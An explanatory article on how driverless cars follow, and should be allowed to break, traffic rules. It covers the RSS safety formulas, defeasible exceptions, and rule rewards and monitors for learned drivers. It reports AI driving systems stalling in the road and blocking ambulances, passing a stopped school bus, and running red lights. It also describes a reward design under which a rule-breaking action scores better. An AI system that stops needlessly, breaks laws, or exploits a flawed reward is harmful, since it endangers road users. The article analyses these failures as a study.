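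The number of cars also changes the risk. If each of the 53,822 vehicles made one rolling stop a day, the fleet would make nearly 20 million a year. One injury per ten million rolling stops, a rate too low for any individual driver to notice, would mean about two injuries a year across the fleet.

### When stopping is the wrong answer

A car that is not allowed to break any rule can at least stop when the right action is unclear, which is roughly the idea behind the minimal risk condition. But the rule "when in doubt, stop" also has exceptions.

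In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car then tried to pull over, as a car normally should after a crash, and dragged the pedestrian along. The safe choice was to stay where it was and block the lane. The rule that a car should clear the lane after a crash therefore needs an exception for when someone may be under the car. That may be hard to rule out when the car's sensors mostly face outwards.

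During the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, Waymo cars had the opposite fault. They stopped in the road, and human drivers had to swerve round them. Cars usually run into uncertain situations one at a time, but a power failure can affect every car in a district at once. If 700 cars asked Waymo's 70 or so remote agents for help together and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait five minutes, and it might have to ask again at the next dark traffic light.

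Stopped cars have also blocked emergency crews. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stalled in the road in Austin after a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. The car blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand. In San Francisco, transport officials reported in 2023 that driverless taxis had repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and held up buses and trams.

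This June 2026 paper argues that the minimal risk condition reduces the car's uncertainty and its risk of a collision but may still leave the car in someone's way. Stopping is safe only if everyone else can work around a stationary car, and an ambulance crew often can't. The 0.1% threshold for school buses was based on a miss being 1,000 times worse than a needless stop. If the needless stop blocks an ambulance and is therefore 100 times as bad as usual, the threshold rises to about 9%. A car that always uses the lower threshold will stop too readily in front of emergency vehicles.

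The paper offers limited evidence for its argument. Tandon and colleagues list 11 incidents, which they call a small sample, and they note that nobody collects such reports consistently, so the list can't show how often cars stop in bad places. One of the 11 involved a delivery robot. At least four involved cars that moved when they should have stayed still, including the Cruise car and one that drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. These cases support improving cars' judgement about when to stop, rather than simply making them stop less.

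Their main remedy is for cars to take instructions from people at the scene. In one study they cite, software recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, darkness or bad weather would make gestures harder to recognise. The car would also have to judge whether the person waving had authority, or else any passer-by could direct it through a red light.

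### How to write an exception

Under Esterle and colleagues' approach to exceptions, the pavement rule would become "if there is no emergency, stay off the pavement". This works when the software can determine whether there is an emergency. When it can't, it cannot confirm that the rule's condition is met, so the rule no longer clearly applies.

A defeasible rule avoids this because it holds unless the software can show that a listed exception applies. A small set might look like this:

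1. Stay off the pavement.
2. If an emergency vehicle needs to pass, the car may mount the pavement at up to 5 km/h. (Overrides rule 1.)
3. If anyone is on that stretch of pavement, stay off it. (Overrides rule 2.)

If the ADS detects a siren but can't determine whether the ambulance needs to pass, rule 1 still applies and the car stays in the road. If it determines that the ambulance does need to pass, rule 2 permits the car to leave the road. If it then detects a pedestrian on the pavement, rule 3 cancels that permission.

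The rules still have a dangerous fault. If a parked van hides part of the pavement, the ADS can't detect anyone behind it, so rule 3 doesn't apply and the car may drive onto the hidden stretch. Rule 3 should instead read "stay off unless the sensors have confirmed that the pavement is empty". For every exception, engineers have to decide what the car should assume when its sensors can't confirm whether the exception applies.

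Rule 2 is also only a permission, so the planner still weighs the ambulance's delay against the bump over the kerb, and a company could leave the rule out altogether. If the public wants cars to make way, the rule has to require it. Unlike defeasible rules, a rulebook would still count the car on the pavement as breaking a rule, though for the sake of a more important one.

Reviewers of such a list need to know where each exception came from. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to record this during design, by linking each permitted manoeuvre to its source, such as a section of the traffic code, and to the assumptions behind it. At a pedestrian crossing, engineers might assume that an adult who steps out beside the marked area will wait for the car, while a child may think the markings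 give right of way there too. When the researchers applied the method to two German examples, the written assumptions made gaps in the specification easier to find and address. In such a record, the source for rule 2 could be a statute, but the only source for Tesla's rolling stop would have been the fact that drivers do it.

A driving model trained on examples can learn exceptions without being given a list. With enough examples, it might learn that a police officer's wave overrides a red light, even in situations no engineer thought of. But recorded driving contains few emergencies and many habitual violations, so the model would see far more examples of speeding than of making way for ambulances. A compromise is to have the model judge whether someone is directing traffic and a written rule determine what the car may do in response.

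### Which exceptions to allow

One argument for strict obedience is that it makes driverless cars predictable. If they never mount the pavement, people can walk there without watching for them. But a car that obeys every rule can also surprise people, as happened when drivers had to swerve round stationary Waymo cars.

Accountability is a stronger reason for strictness. A human driver who swerves makes one decision under pressure, which a court can judge afterwards, while a company that programs a breach decides calmly and for every car it runs. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety could not see how a manufacturer would escape liability for a collision if it had deliberately programmed the car to break the law. Excused breaches would be easier to defend if companies had to report each one. Transport for West Midlands, a regional transport authority, suggested requiring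 reports when cars mount the pavement to avoid a collision and allowing an independent body to investigate.

Exceptions can also become routine. The Transport Systems Catapult predicted that any tolerance on speed would become the new limit, because manufacturers would compete to make their cars attractive. Software errors can have the same effect. Suppose a genuine reason to mount the pavement arises once in a million miles, and the ADS wrongly detects one every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would then mount the pavement about 22 times a week, and 20 of those would be mistakes.

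For an exception this rare, the harm done when the car is wrong matters more than the benefit when it is right. Creeping onto a confirmed empty pavement at 5 km/h does little damage even if no ambulance is coming, but swerving onto it at about 50 km/h could kill someone. Engineers can safely program the slow move, but should leave out the swerve unless cars become far more reliable at recognizing when it is needed. The case for an exception is weakest for rules that drivers customarily break, because a legislature that considers those breaches harmless can change the rule for everyone. An American city that sees no danger in rolling stops at a quiet intersection can replace the stop signs with yield signs.

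The same test distinguishes between the two ways of helping the ambulance stuck behind a car and a school bus on a narrow street. Rolling forward a metre into a gap between parked cars does almost no harm if the ambulance turns out to be heading down another street, so a legislature could reasonably add an exception for this move to the school bus law. Driving past the bus could kill a child if the ADS wrongly concluded that nobody was crossing. Texas already has a suitable exception for that case, which lets a car pass when the bus driver, who can see the children, signals it to go.

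## Defining safety by distance and blame

A car could follow every rule and exception for particular situations, such as a stopped school bus or an approaching ambulance, and still drive too close to the car in front. In 2017 Mobileye published a general definition of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It replaces a long list of traffic rules with a few formulas for the distances a car must keep and what it must do when a distance becomes too short. A car that obeys the formulas should never cause a crash, although other drivers may crash into it.

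RSS guarantees no more than that because no car could. A car surrounded by other vehicles in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop them from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who devised RSS, point out that a car could avoid this risk only by staying in the car park. They therefore based RSS on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under RSS, a car has to be ready for the worst that other road users might reasonably do, but not for everything that is physically possible.

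The researchers also doubted that test driving could show a car to be safe. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and they wanted driverless cars to be 1,000 times safer. Checking that would take about a billion hours of driving. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) calculate that this would require 1,000 people to drive day and night for 114 years, and to start again whenever the software changed. A mathematical proof, by contrast, covers every situation that meets its assumptions and remains valid for new software that obeys the same formulas.

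RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so.

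### The gap to the car in front

Suppose two cars are travelling in the same lane and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs enough room to stop behind it, even if the rear car was speeding up until the moment it reacted. Four distances determine the gap:

- During its response time ρ, the rear car travels v_r·ρ at its original speed v_r.
- If it accelerates at a rate a during that time, it travels a further ½·a·ρ².
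- Its speed is then v_r + a·ρ. If it brakes at a rate b_r, it needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) to stop, by the same formula as for any braking distance.
- The front car also moves while it brakes. At speed v_f and its hardest braking rate b_f, it travels v_f²/(2·b_f), which gives the rear car that much more room.

The minimum gap is the sum of the first three distances minus the fourth, or zero if the result is negative:

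d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

The table applies the formula to two cars at 35 mph, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and a front car that brakes at 8 m/s².

| Distance (m) | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled at the original speed during the response | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Added by accelerating | 0.3 | 0.3 |
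| Rear car's braking distance | 34.6 | 23.1 |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Minimum gap | 27.4 | 15.9 |

The rear car's braking rate in the formula is the minimum it must apply, which may be well below what its brakes can do. At 4 m/s², the gap at this speed is close to the 28 metres given by the German rule of thumb, which is half the speedometer reading in metres. At 6 m/s², the gap is a little over half that.

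A shorter gap lets a road carry more cars. At 35 mph, a lane of 5-metre cars can carry about 2,700 an hour with the shorter gap and 1,700 with the longer one. But if engineers choose a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, the rear car will, in the worst case, hit the front car at more than 20 mph. The formula can't determine which rate to use, because the choice depends on how much risk is acceptable in return for more traffic.

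The same is true of the front car's braking. If the rear car had to assume the front car could stop instantly, it would need a gap of about 43 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, with different ones for wet or icy roads, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

Under RSS, a gap below the minimum is dangerous and requires a "proper response". The rear car has its response time to react, then must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_f. A front car that brakes at 6 m/s² for a school bus therefore stays within its limit, and the driver behind is responsible for leaving enough room.

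Two cars side by side have no gap along the road, but they are safe if far enough apart sideways. RSS therefore counts a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too short. The sideways formula assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. If they accelerate sideways and then correct at 1 m/s², with the same half-second response, each moves 25 centimetres closer, so they need half a metre between them plus a small margin. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that has drifted towards its neighbour must stop drifting, while a car that has closed in from behind must brake.

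### A child behind a parked car

The fourth rule, on limited visibility, is harder to turn into a number. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². The highest speed v at which the car can stop in time satisfies

0.5·v + v²/12 = 10

which is the same as v² + 6v − 120 = 0. The positive solution is v = −3 + √129, or about 8.4 m/s (19 mph). If the car might also be accelerating at 2 m/s² during the response time, as in the formula for following distance, the limit falls to about 7.5 m/s (17 mph).

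The child's risk rises quickly above that limit, because a faster car uses up more of the 10 metres before it starts to brake.

| Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 18 mph | None: the car stops in time |
| 20 mph | 8 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 30 mph | 26 mph |
| 35 mph | 33 mph |

A strict version of the fourth rule would limit cars to 19 mph wherever a parked car 10 metres ahead could hide a child. RSS is less strict. A car must assume that any hidden spot might contain a road user, but it may ignore possibilities that RSS classes as unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include among these a pedestrian darting out from behind a parked car, so a driverless car may pass parked cars at normal speed.

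RSS limits how fast a car must assume hidden road users might be moving. Without these limits, a car could never pull out past a building, because it could never rule out a hidden car coming fast enough to cause a crash. The limits can vary with the place and with who has priority. A regulator could let cars assume that nobody will run out from the pavement of a fast main road, but require them to allow for a running child on a street beside a school. Whether a car passes parked vehicles at 19 mph or 35 mph would then depend on the value assigned to that street.

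### What the proofs cover

The original proof that a car obeying RSS will not hit the car in front works by induction. If the gap is safe at the start, the car can drive freely until the gap becomes too short. It then makes the proper response, and the formula guarantees enough room to finish that response without a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies. The car checks each nearby vehicle separately and follows the strictest of the resulting limits, so it doesn't need to analyse the whole scene at once.

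Roohi and colleagues objected that the 2017 proofs were done by hand and sometimes only sketched. They knew of no automatic verification tool that could even express the claims. They also noted that the proofs assume each car measures the others' speeds exactly. If the front car is doing 30 mph but the rear car's sensors measure 35, a gap based on braking at 4 m/s² will be about 4 metres too short.

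In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. They proved that two cars following the formulas in one lane never collide, whether travelling in the same direction or towards each other. For cars travelling in the same direction, the proof relies on one condition always holding: if the front car braked its hardest and the rear car braked as gently as permitted, the rear car would not stop beyond the point where the front car stopped.

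They also proved that with any shorter gap, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. The 27 metres in the example therefore include no margin beyond what is built into the assumptions.

The computer-checked proof assumes that the cars start at a safe distance, respond within the stated time and stay within the stated limits on acceleration and braking. Its model of motion leaves out tyre friction, so it doesn't represent a skid. The model also leaves out sideways movement, which Strauss and Mitsch call future work, so the proof doesn't cover a car cutting in front of another.

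The proof also requires the rear car's assumed braking to be gentler than the front car's, which may not hold for a car behind a heavy lorry. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the lorry is doing 15 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The car needs 25 metres to stop and the lorry 28, so with no response delay the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car is closing on the lorry at 5 m/s and needs a gap of about 3 metres to avoid hitting it. The simplest remedy is for the car to assume that the lorry can brake harder than it can.

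Software can also fail to follow the formulas. Strauss and Mitsch simulated a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response, and the car crashed. A monitor derived from the proof raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision.

### Who chooses the assumptions

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what safety models for driverless cars should assume about other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable movements of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in an initial set of driving scenarios. The standard isn't tied to RSS, and IEEE's working group has published examples of several formal safety models that use it.

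A standard of this kind makes it harder for a company to leave out an assumption, but someone still has to choose the numbers. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives developers methods for choosing and validating values for each scenario. The working group warns on its IEEE page that following this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Two companies could use sound methods and still reach different values. If one assumed that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and the other allowed for 10 m/s², their minimum gaps in the earlier example would be about 27 and 30 metres. IEEE approved an amendment to the standard in 2025.

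Researchers still build on RSS. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenes for testing driving software, uses a modified version. It treats the RSS distances as deliberately conservative, which is desirable on the road but leaves out some useful tests, because a car can be closer than RSS allows and still be physically able to avoid a crash. The system therefore recalculates the distances based on physical limits and looks for scenes in which a crash is avoidable but the software fails to avoid it.

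*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that a car hands over to computers outside the car. Delay matters in that arrangement because, in the earlier example with braking at 4 m/s², each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 2.5 metres to the minimum gap.

These are research projects, so they don't show how widely cars on the road use RSS. Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye has based its own self-driving car on RSS.

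Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes a way to use RSS without proving anything about a car's main driving software. The main software drives as long as the RSS distances are safe. When one is about to become unsafe, a second module hands control to a much simpler controller that carries out the proper response, and the main software takes over again once the distance is safe. The safety proof depends only on the second module and the simpler controller, so the main software can be too complex to verify.

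Each formula covers a particular scenario, such as following in a lane or crossing a junction, and Hasuo acknowledges that the number of scenarios is huge. In any scenario without a formula, the main software drives the car without the safety guarantee. The guarantee also fails if the car's sensors give the safety module wrong positions or miss an object.

### Not to blame, but not harmless

RSS defines safety in terms of responsibility, and a car can do harm it could have prevented without being responsible for it. In one of the original paper's examples, a pedestrian is standing at a crossing with a red signal, and a car approaches with a green one. Under RSS, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision.

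Most people would probably accept that for an adult pedestrian, but many would expect a careful driver to slow down for a six-year-old with a football. Hasuo compares the five rules to a contract that every road user must respect and may expect others to respect. A six-year-old cannot be held to such a contract. RSS could partly allow for this by assuming that children behave differently from adults, but the car would then have to recognise children reliably.

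The main reply to this criticism is the fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash even when someone else has created the danger. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards an RSS car and doesn't correct. The RSS car predicts where the other car will go if it carries on as it is. It must then brake or steer away if that would avoid the crash and restore a safe distance without breaking its duties to anyone else. The other driver's fault therefore doesn't excuse a crash that the RSS car could have avoided.

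The fifth rule imposes a duty only once a situation is already dangerous. It does not require the car to slow down beforehand in case the child runs out. A car travelling at 35 mph cannot stop in time if the child appears 10 metres ahead.

The duty also covers only manoeuvres that avoid the crash completely. Read literally, the definitions don't require a car that has priority to brake when it can no longer avoid a pedestrian, even though braking would reduce the injury. Engineers would surely make the car brake anyway, but they would need another rule to require it, such as the rulebook score for collision severity that Censi and colleagues suggested.

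Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, raised a different criticism, about crashes between other vehicles. They translated parts of RSS into a logic of duties and permissions to find out what followed from them. Because an RSS car checks its distance from each vehicle separately, it has no duty to consider whether its driving might make two other vehicles collide. For example, a car might brake repeatedly for no good reason, making the car behind it brake each time, until a third car runs into the second. The first car helped cause the crash even though it kept every distance RSS requires.

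Driverless cars share the road with people who follow too closely, and an RSS car could protect them by braking smoothly, with almost no downside. Defenders of RSS can answer that the third driver was following too closely, and that there would have been no crash if everyone had obeyed the formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do prove by hand that there would be no collisions if all road users followed RSS. The proof is a useful check that the formulas don't contradict one another, but it doesn't apply when some drivers follow too closely.

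Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also found a gap in the third rule. It forbids taking the right of way but doesn't require anyone to give it, so four cars at a junction could all obey it and wait forever. They suggest adding that the group must let one car go. They left out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague to formalise. That seems too harsh, since the 2017 paper defines both, although its definition for limited visibility depends on values it leaves open.

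A definition based on blame also appeals to manufacturers. Hasuo considers this a benefit, because companies may hold back driverless cars if they can't tell which crashes they will have to pay for. The risk is that a company could reduce its liability by choosing convenient assumptions about other road users. Having regulators set the values for those assumptions, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, would remove much of that risk.

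### The school bus test

None of the RSS formulas requires a car to stop for a school bus. The Waymo car hit nobody when it drove past the loading bus on East Oltorf Street. Unless a child was close to its path, it probably kept every distance that RSS requires. In that case, an RSS safety layer would not have stopped it.

Engineers could partly build the law into RSS by changing who has priority. The model already allows priority to vary, for instance with the lights at a pedestrian crossing. While a bus had its red lights on, pedestrians could have priority over the whole road around it, so an approaching car would have to slow down enough to be able to stop for a child who ran out from behind the bus.

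But once the car's sensors had found the area empty, RSS would let it drive slowly past the bus, while Texas law would still require it to wait. Waiting matters when the sensors have missed a child, which is also when the RSS guarantee fails. A car that uses RSS therefore still needs the school bus rule as a separate constraint.

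## Rules for cars that learn to drive from data

Engineers can add the school bus rule as a separate constraint when a planner compares trajectories one by one. It is less clear where the rule would go in a learned driver, a driving system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve all rely heavily on learning in 2026, but they differ in what they add to the learned system.

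### Why developers turned to learning

Censi and colleagues expected to need about 200 hand-written rules for Massachusetts or Singapore. That makes 19,900 pairs of rules, any of which might conflict in some situation. Driving software accumulated separate components in a similar way. Waymo says early systems had one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to detect when a light turned green, a design it calls "modular spaghetti". It now uses fewer, larger models that learn from the data which details matter.

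Examples also contain knowledge that nobody has written down. In a post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data. One of his examples, according to Teslarati, is whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A written rule would have to account for the puddle's depth, the lane's width and the distance to the next oncoming car, while thousands of recordings show roughly how drivers weigh all three.

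Elluswamy also objects to the boundaries between components. If the recognition stage outputs only "pedestrian, standing, 12 metres ahead", the planner cannot use the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. In an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving actions, training adjusts all the stages together, so useful details can pass between them even if no engineer listed those details.

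### What the companies put around the network

Waymo trains its model end to end, but a separate validation layer tests each trajectory. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo describes the validation layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is more than a list of written rules. The company does not specify which traffic laws the layer covers.

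Tesla uses a single end-to-end network with cameras and no lidar, radar or detailed maps, according to the page for Elluswamy's keynote *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). It is unclear from his account of the training whether Tesla also checks the network's output against written rules. Tesla has used written rules in the past, since its rolling stop function had seven explicit conditions.

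Wayve's founder, Alex Kendall, chose end-to-end learning in 2017, when most rivals used hard-coded rules, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. The University of Cambridge, where he did his doctorate, describes the system as learning from experience like a human driver. Wayve's February 2026 funding announcement, published by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, mentions a "safety-by-design architecture". That architecture could include explicit checks, but the phrase alone doesn't show that it does.

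### What a car learns by imitation

The simplest way to train a driving model is to record what human drivers do and adjust the model until its actions are close to theirs. A common measure of closeness is the squared difference between the model's action and the driver's. Suppose that in recordings of stopped school buses, nine drivers in ten stop and the tenth passes at 35 mph. The speed with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 3.5 mph, so the model would creep past the bus, which none of the drivers did.

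A model that predicts several possible trajectories avoids this averaging. But if it chooses each one as often as drivers did, it will pass one bus in ten. If it always chooses the most common one, it will stop for the bus, but it will also roll through any stop sign where most drivers do. Developers can remove violations from the recordings, but they then need software that recognises violations, and that software needs the same definitions of "approaching" and "stopped" as a written rule.

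Stopped school buses are also rare. If one recorded second in 100,000 shows a stopped bus with its signals on, a model that gets every such second wrong and everything else right is still 99.999% accurate. Developers can add simulated buses or give the real ones more weight in training, but only if they know that buses need attention.

Waymo has partly moved away from imitating people. The company reports that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven data. Its Critic, the model that grades driving, flags poor behaviour on the road, and Waymo generates better alternatives for training. This reduces the influence of human habits but makes training depend heavily on the Critic's standards. If the Critic had not flagged the cars that passed school buses in 2025, those recordings could have gone into training as ordinary driving.

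A fault is also harder to repair in a single network. Waymo could fix its 2025 defect by changing the priority between two duties. With a single network, engineers would have to add examples, retrain it and check that nothing else had got worse. Mobileye, which competes with Tesla, makes this objection in *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving*, arguing that every update to one huge model requires careful balancing.

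### The investigation into Tesla

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a person must supervise. The investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). Cars had driven through red lights and, in some cases, in the wrong direction.

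NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December, asks for information to assess how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. According to EVMagz, the agency had 80 reports by then: 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply.

The investigation was still active in March 2026, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The headline refers to a different investigation, which NHTSA opened in 2024 to examine how the system performs in reduced visibility. Neither investigation is itself a finding that the software broke the law because of how it learned.

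The 80 reports don't show whether the network copied drivers who run red lights, failed to detect the lights or made some other mistake. In each case, a supervising driver also failed to prevent the violation. Some of the early reports came from one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a problem with that location more than a general tendency to run red lights.

### Rules as a reward

One way to put a rule back is to reward the model for following it. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, first trained a small model to imitate driving in about 20,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The driver it imitated was itself a program. The model then proposed four slightly different combinations of throttle and steering for each scene. Software projected each a short way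 ahead and applied three checks based on the British Highway Code:

- The car's speed must not exceed the lowest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
- The gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least the normal stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of four factors for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle.
- The car must begin to slow when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority at certain junctions and crossings.

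A check scores +1 if the action passes, −1 if it fails and 0 if the check doesn't apply. The reward is the average score on the checks that apply, plus a bonus of up to 0.05, minus the squared difference from the original driver's action. Training makes the proposals with above-average rewards more likely.

The researchers compared three versions of this training on about 3,600 new images. The table shows the best one.

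| Result | Imitation only | With rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Speed check passed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Yielding check passed | 0% | 100% |
| Average following-distance score, from −1 to +1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The imitation-only model passed 92.9% of the checks overall but failed to slow every time it had to yield. The average stayed high because the other checks applied far more often. The researchers attribute the failures on ice to the demonstrations, which sometimes broke the rules. Following distance hardly improved, perhaps because it depends on what the car ahead does next.

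The wording of a reward matters. The yielding check, for example, requires the car to begin slowing but not to stop or let the pedestrian cross. A school bus check written the same way would reward a car that slowed and then drove past the bus, which is what happened in the first known case, according to Waymo's recall report.

None of the three checks rewards progress either, and a car can usually satisfy them by driving more slowly. On straight roads, the best version braked in 38.7% of its decisions, compared with about 30% for the other two. Only the penalty for differing from the original driver discourages needless braking.

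That penalty can also make training favour a violation. Suppose all three checks apply, and the original driver's action passes two and fails the third. Copying that action earns a reward of about 0.37. Passing all three earns 1.05 before the penalty, but if that means releasing the throttle completely when the driver had it fully open, the penalty is 1 and the reward falls to 0.05. This case is extreme, but as with the planner that passed a school bus to save 40 seconds, the violation scores better because one fault can outweigh another.

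The checks affected one another in training too. With all three in the reward, the best version had no yielding violations. The yielding violation rate rose to 6.1% when the researchers removed the yielding check, but also to 5.4% when they removed only the speed check and 4.4% when they removed only the distance check. Changing one rule in a reward therefore means testing the others again.

The 97.6% is also a score on the checks the model had trained to pass. If the software describing the scene missed a pedestrian, the yielding check would not apply and no violation would appear. Dagda and colleagues tested only predictions on recorded scenes, so the model never had to deal with the results of its own driving, even in the simulator.

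### A fast monitor with a slow teacher

A monitor can look for violations while the car drives. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can interpret a stopped school bus or a police officer's gestures, but they are slow. In *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the model used for comparison took 2.9 seconds per image, including internet delay. At 35 mph, a car travels about 46 metres in that time.

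Their solution is to use the large model only as a teacher, before the car drives:

1. The large model examines every tenth frame of a simulated drive, from four cameras, and labels it safe or unsafe. The label also applies to the next nine frames, which together last about a second.
2. A second model learns to compress the camera images into a short list of numbers and to predict how those numbers will change.
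3. A small classifier learns which lists of numbers the large model would call unsafe.
4. On the road, the classifier judges the current scene and the predicted scenes for the next five seconds.

The finished monitor takes 9.4 milliseconds to run, during which a car at 35 mph moves about 15 centimetres. It uses two thresholds to keep its answer from flickering between "safe" and "unsafe", so the answer changes only when the score has clearly crossed to the other side.

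On school bus scenes like those in training, the monitor labelled 93.3% of frames correctly and caught 93.1% of the unsafe ones. About 72% of the frames were unsafe, so a monitor that called every frame unsafe would have labelled 72% correctly. Cheng and colleagues also tested school bus scenes with different roads and lighting, for which the monitor had only ten training clips. It still caught 93.1% of unsafe frames, but its accuracy fell to 79.9%. Given these figures and the share of unsafe frames, it must have wrongly flagged about 29% of the safe frames. The large model wrongly flagged about 28%, so training the monitor to imitate it more closely would not have been enough to fix the problem.

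In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, the monitor gave false alarms in 0.98% of frames, or about 18 seconds in total. That would be tolerable if an alarm only slowed the car slightly, but not if it made the car brake hard.

The monitor detected every school bus event, on average 2.8 seconds before the moment the researchers had marked as its start, such as when the bus put out its stop sign. This warning could give a car time to slow gently. But if nearly every school bus in these clips went on to stop, the monitor could have learned to react to the bus itself rather than to signs that it was about to stop.

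The researchers have not yet connected the monitor to a car's brakes. The monitor also outputs only a level of risk, so another part of the ADS would still have to contain the school bus rule.

### Searching for ways to break the law

Engineers can also leave the learned driver unchanged and try to make it fail in simulation. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) translates Chinese traffic laws into temporal logic, the formal language for order and time used earlier for the school bus rule. The software works out the different ways to break each formula and searches for a scene that causes each violation.

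For example, a car can break the formula "always, if the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out, do not pass the bus" by passing with the lights flashing or with the arm out. The search has to find both violations, because a car might respond to one signal and ignore the other. The software starts with random scenes and scores how close the car came to each violation. It keeps the scenes in which the car came closest, changes details such as the weather or another vehicle's speed, and repeats the process.

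The researchers tested whether two versions of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, obeyed 24 traffic laws. They found violations of 14 laws, and 173 of the test scenes also caused accidents. In one scene, the car hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog. Checking only for collisions would have missed some of these violations, just as it would miss a car that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

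The search was only slightly better than chance. In six comparisons, it found an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 possible violations, compared with 15 to 24 for random scenes.

Apollo 6.0, which used deep learning to make decisions, broke all 14 laws and had 96 accidents. Apollo 5.0, whose decisions were fully programmed, broke 12 and had 77. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned model's more aggressive driving. But chance could explain a gap of 19 accidents, and comparing two versions from several years ago can't show that learned drivers generally break more laws.

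Some of the violations may also come from the translation. Chinese law allows vehicles to go on a green light, but the formula requires them to start moving within two time steps. A car that waited longer would violate the formula but not the law as quoted. Other laws, such as a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff, were too vague to translate.

The tests also gave Apollo the true positions of everything around it, so they could not reveal recognition errors. A car could pass every school bus test of this kind and still fail on the road because it mistook a flashing red lamp for a reflection.

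### Several rules at once

Large language models are trained on text that includes traffic codes and can explain the rules, so they might be able to replace some of this machinery. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with multiple-choice questions about simulated scenes, based on traffic rules from five countries. The questions had five levels of difficulty, from a single rule to a conflict in which one rule requires an action that another forbids.

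| Who answered | Single rule | Conflicting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four options | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-5 pro, the best model | 86.9% | 44.2% |
| Human drivers | Over 98% | Over 98% |

When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts rose only to 47.4%, so its errors came mainly from reasoning rather than from seeing the scene. Extra training on the benchmark's own rules and questions, along with other aids, raised the best of five smaller models to 60.2% on conflicts.

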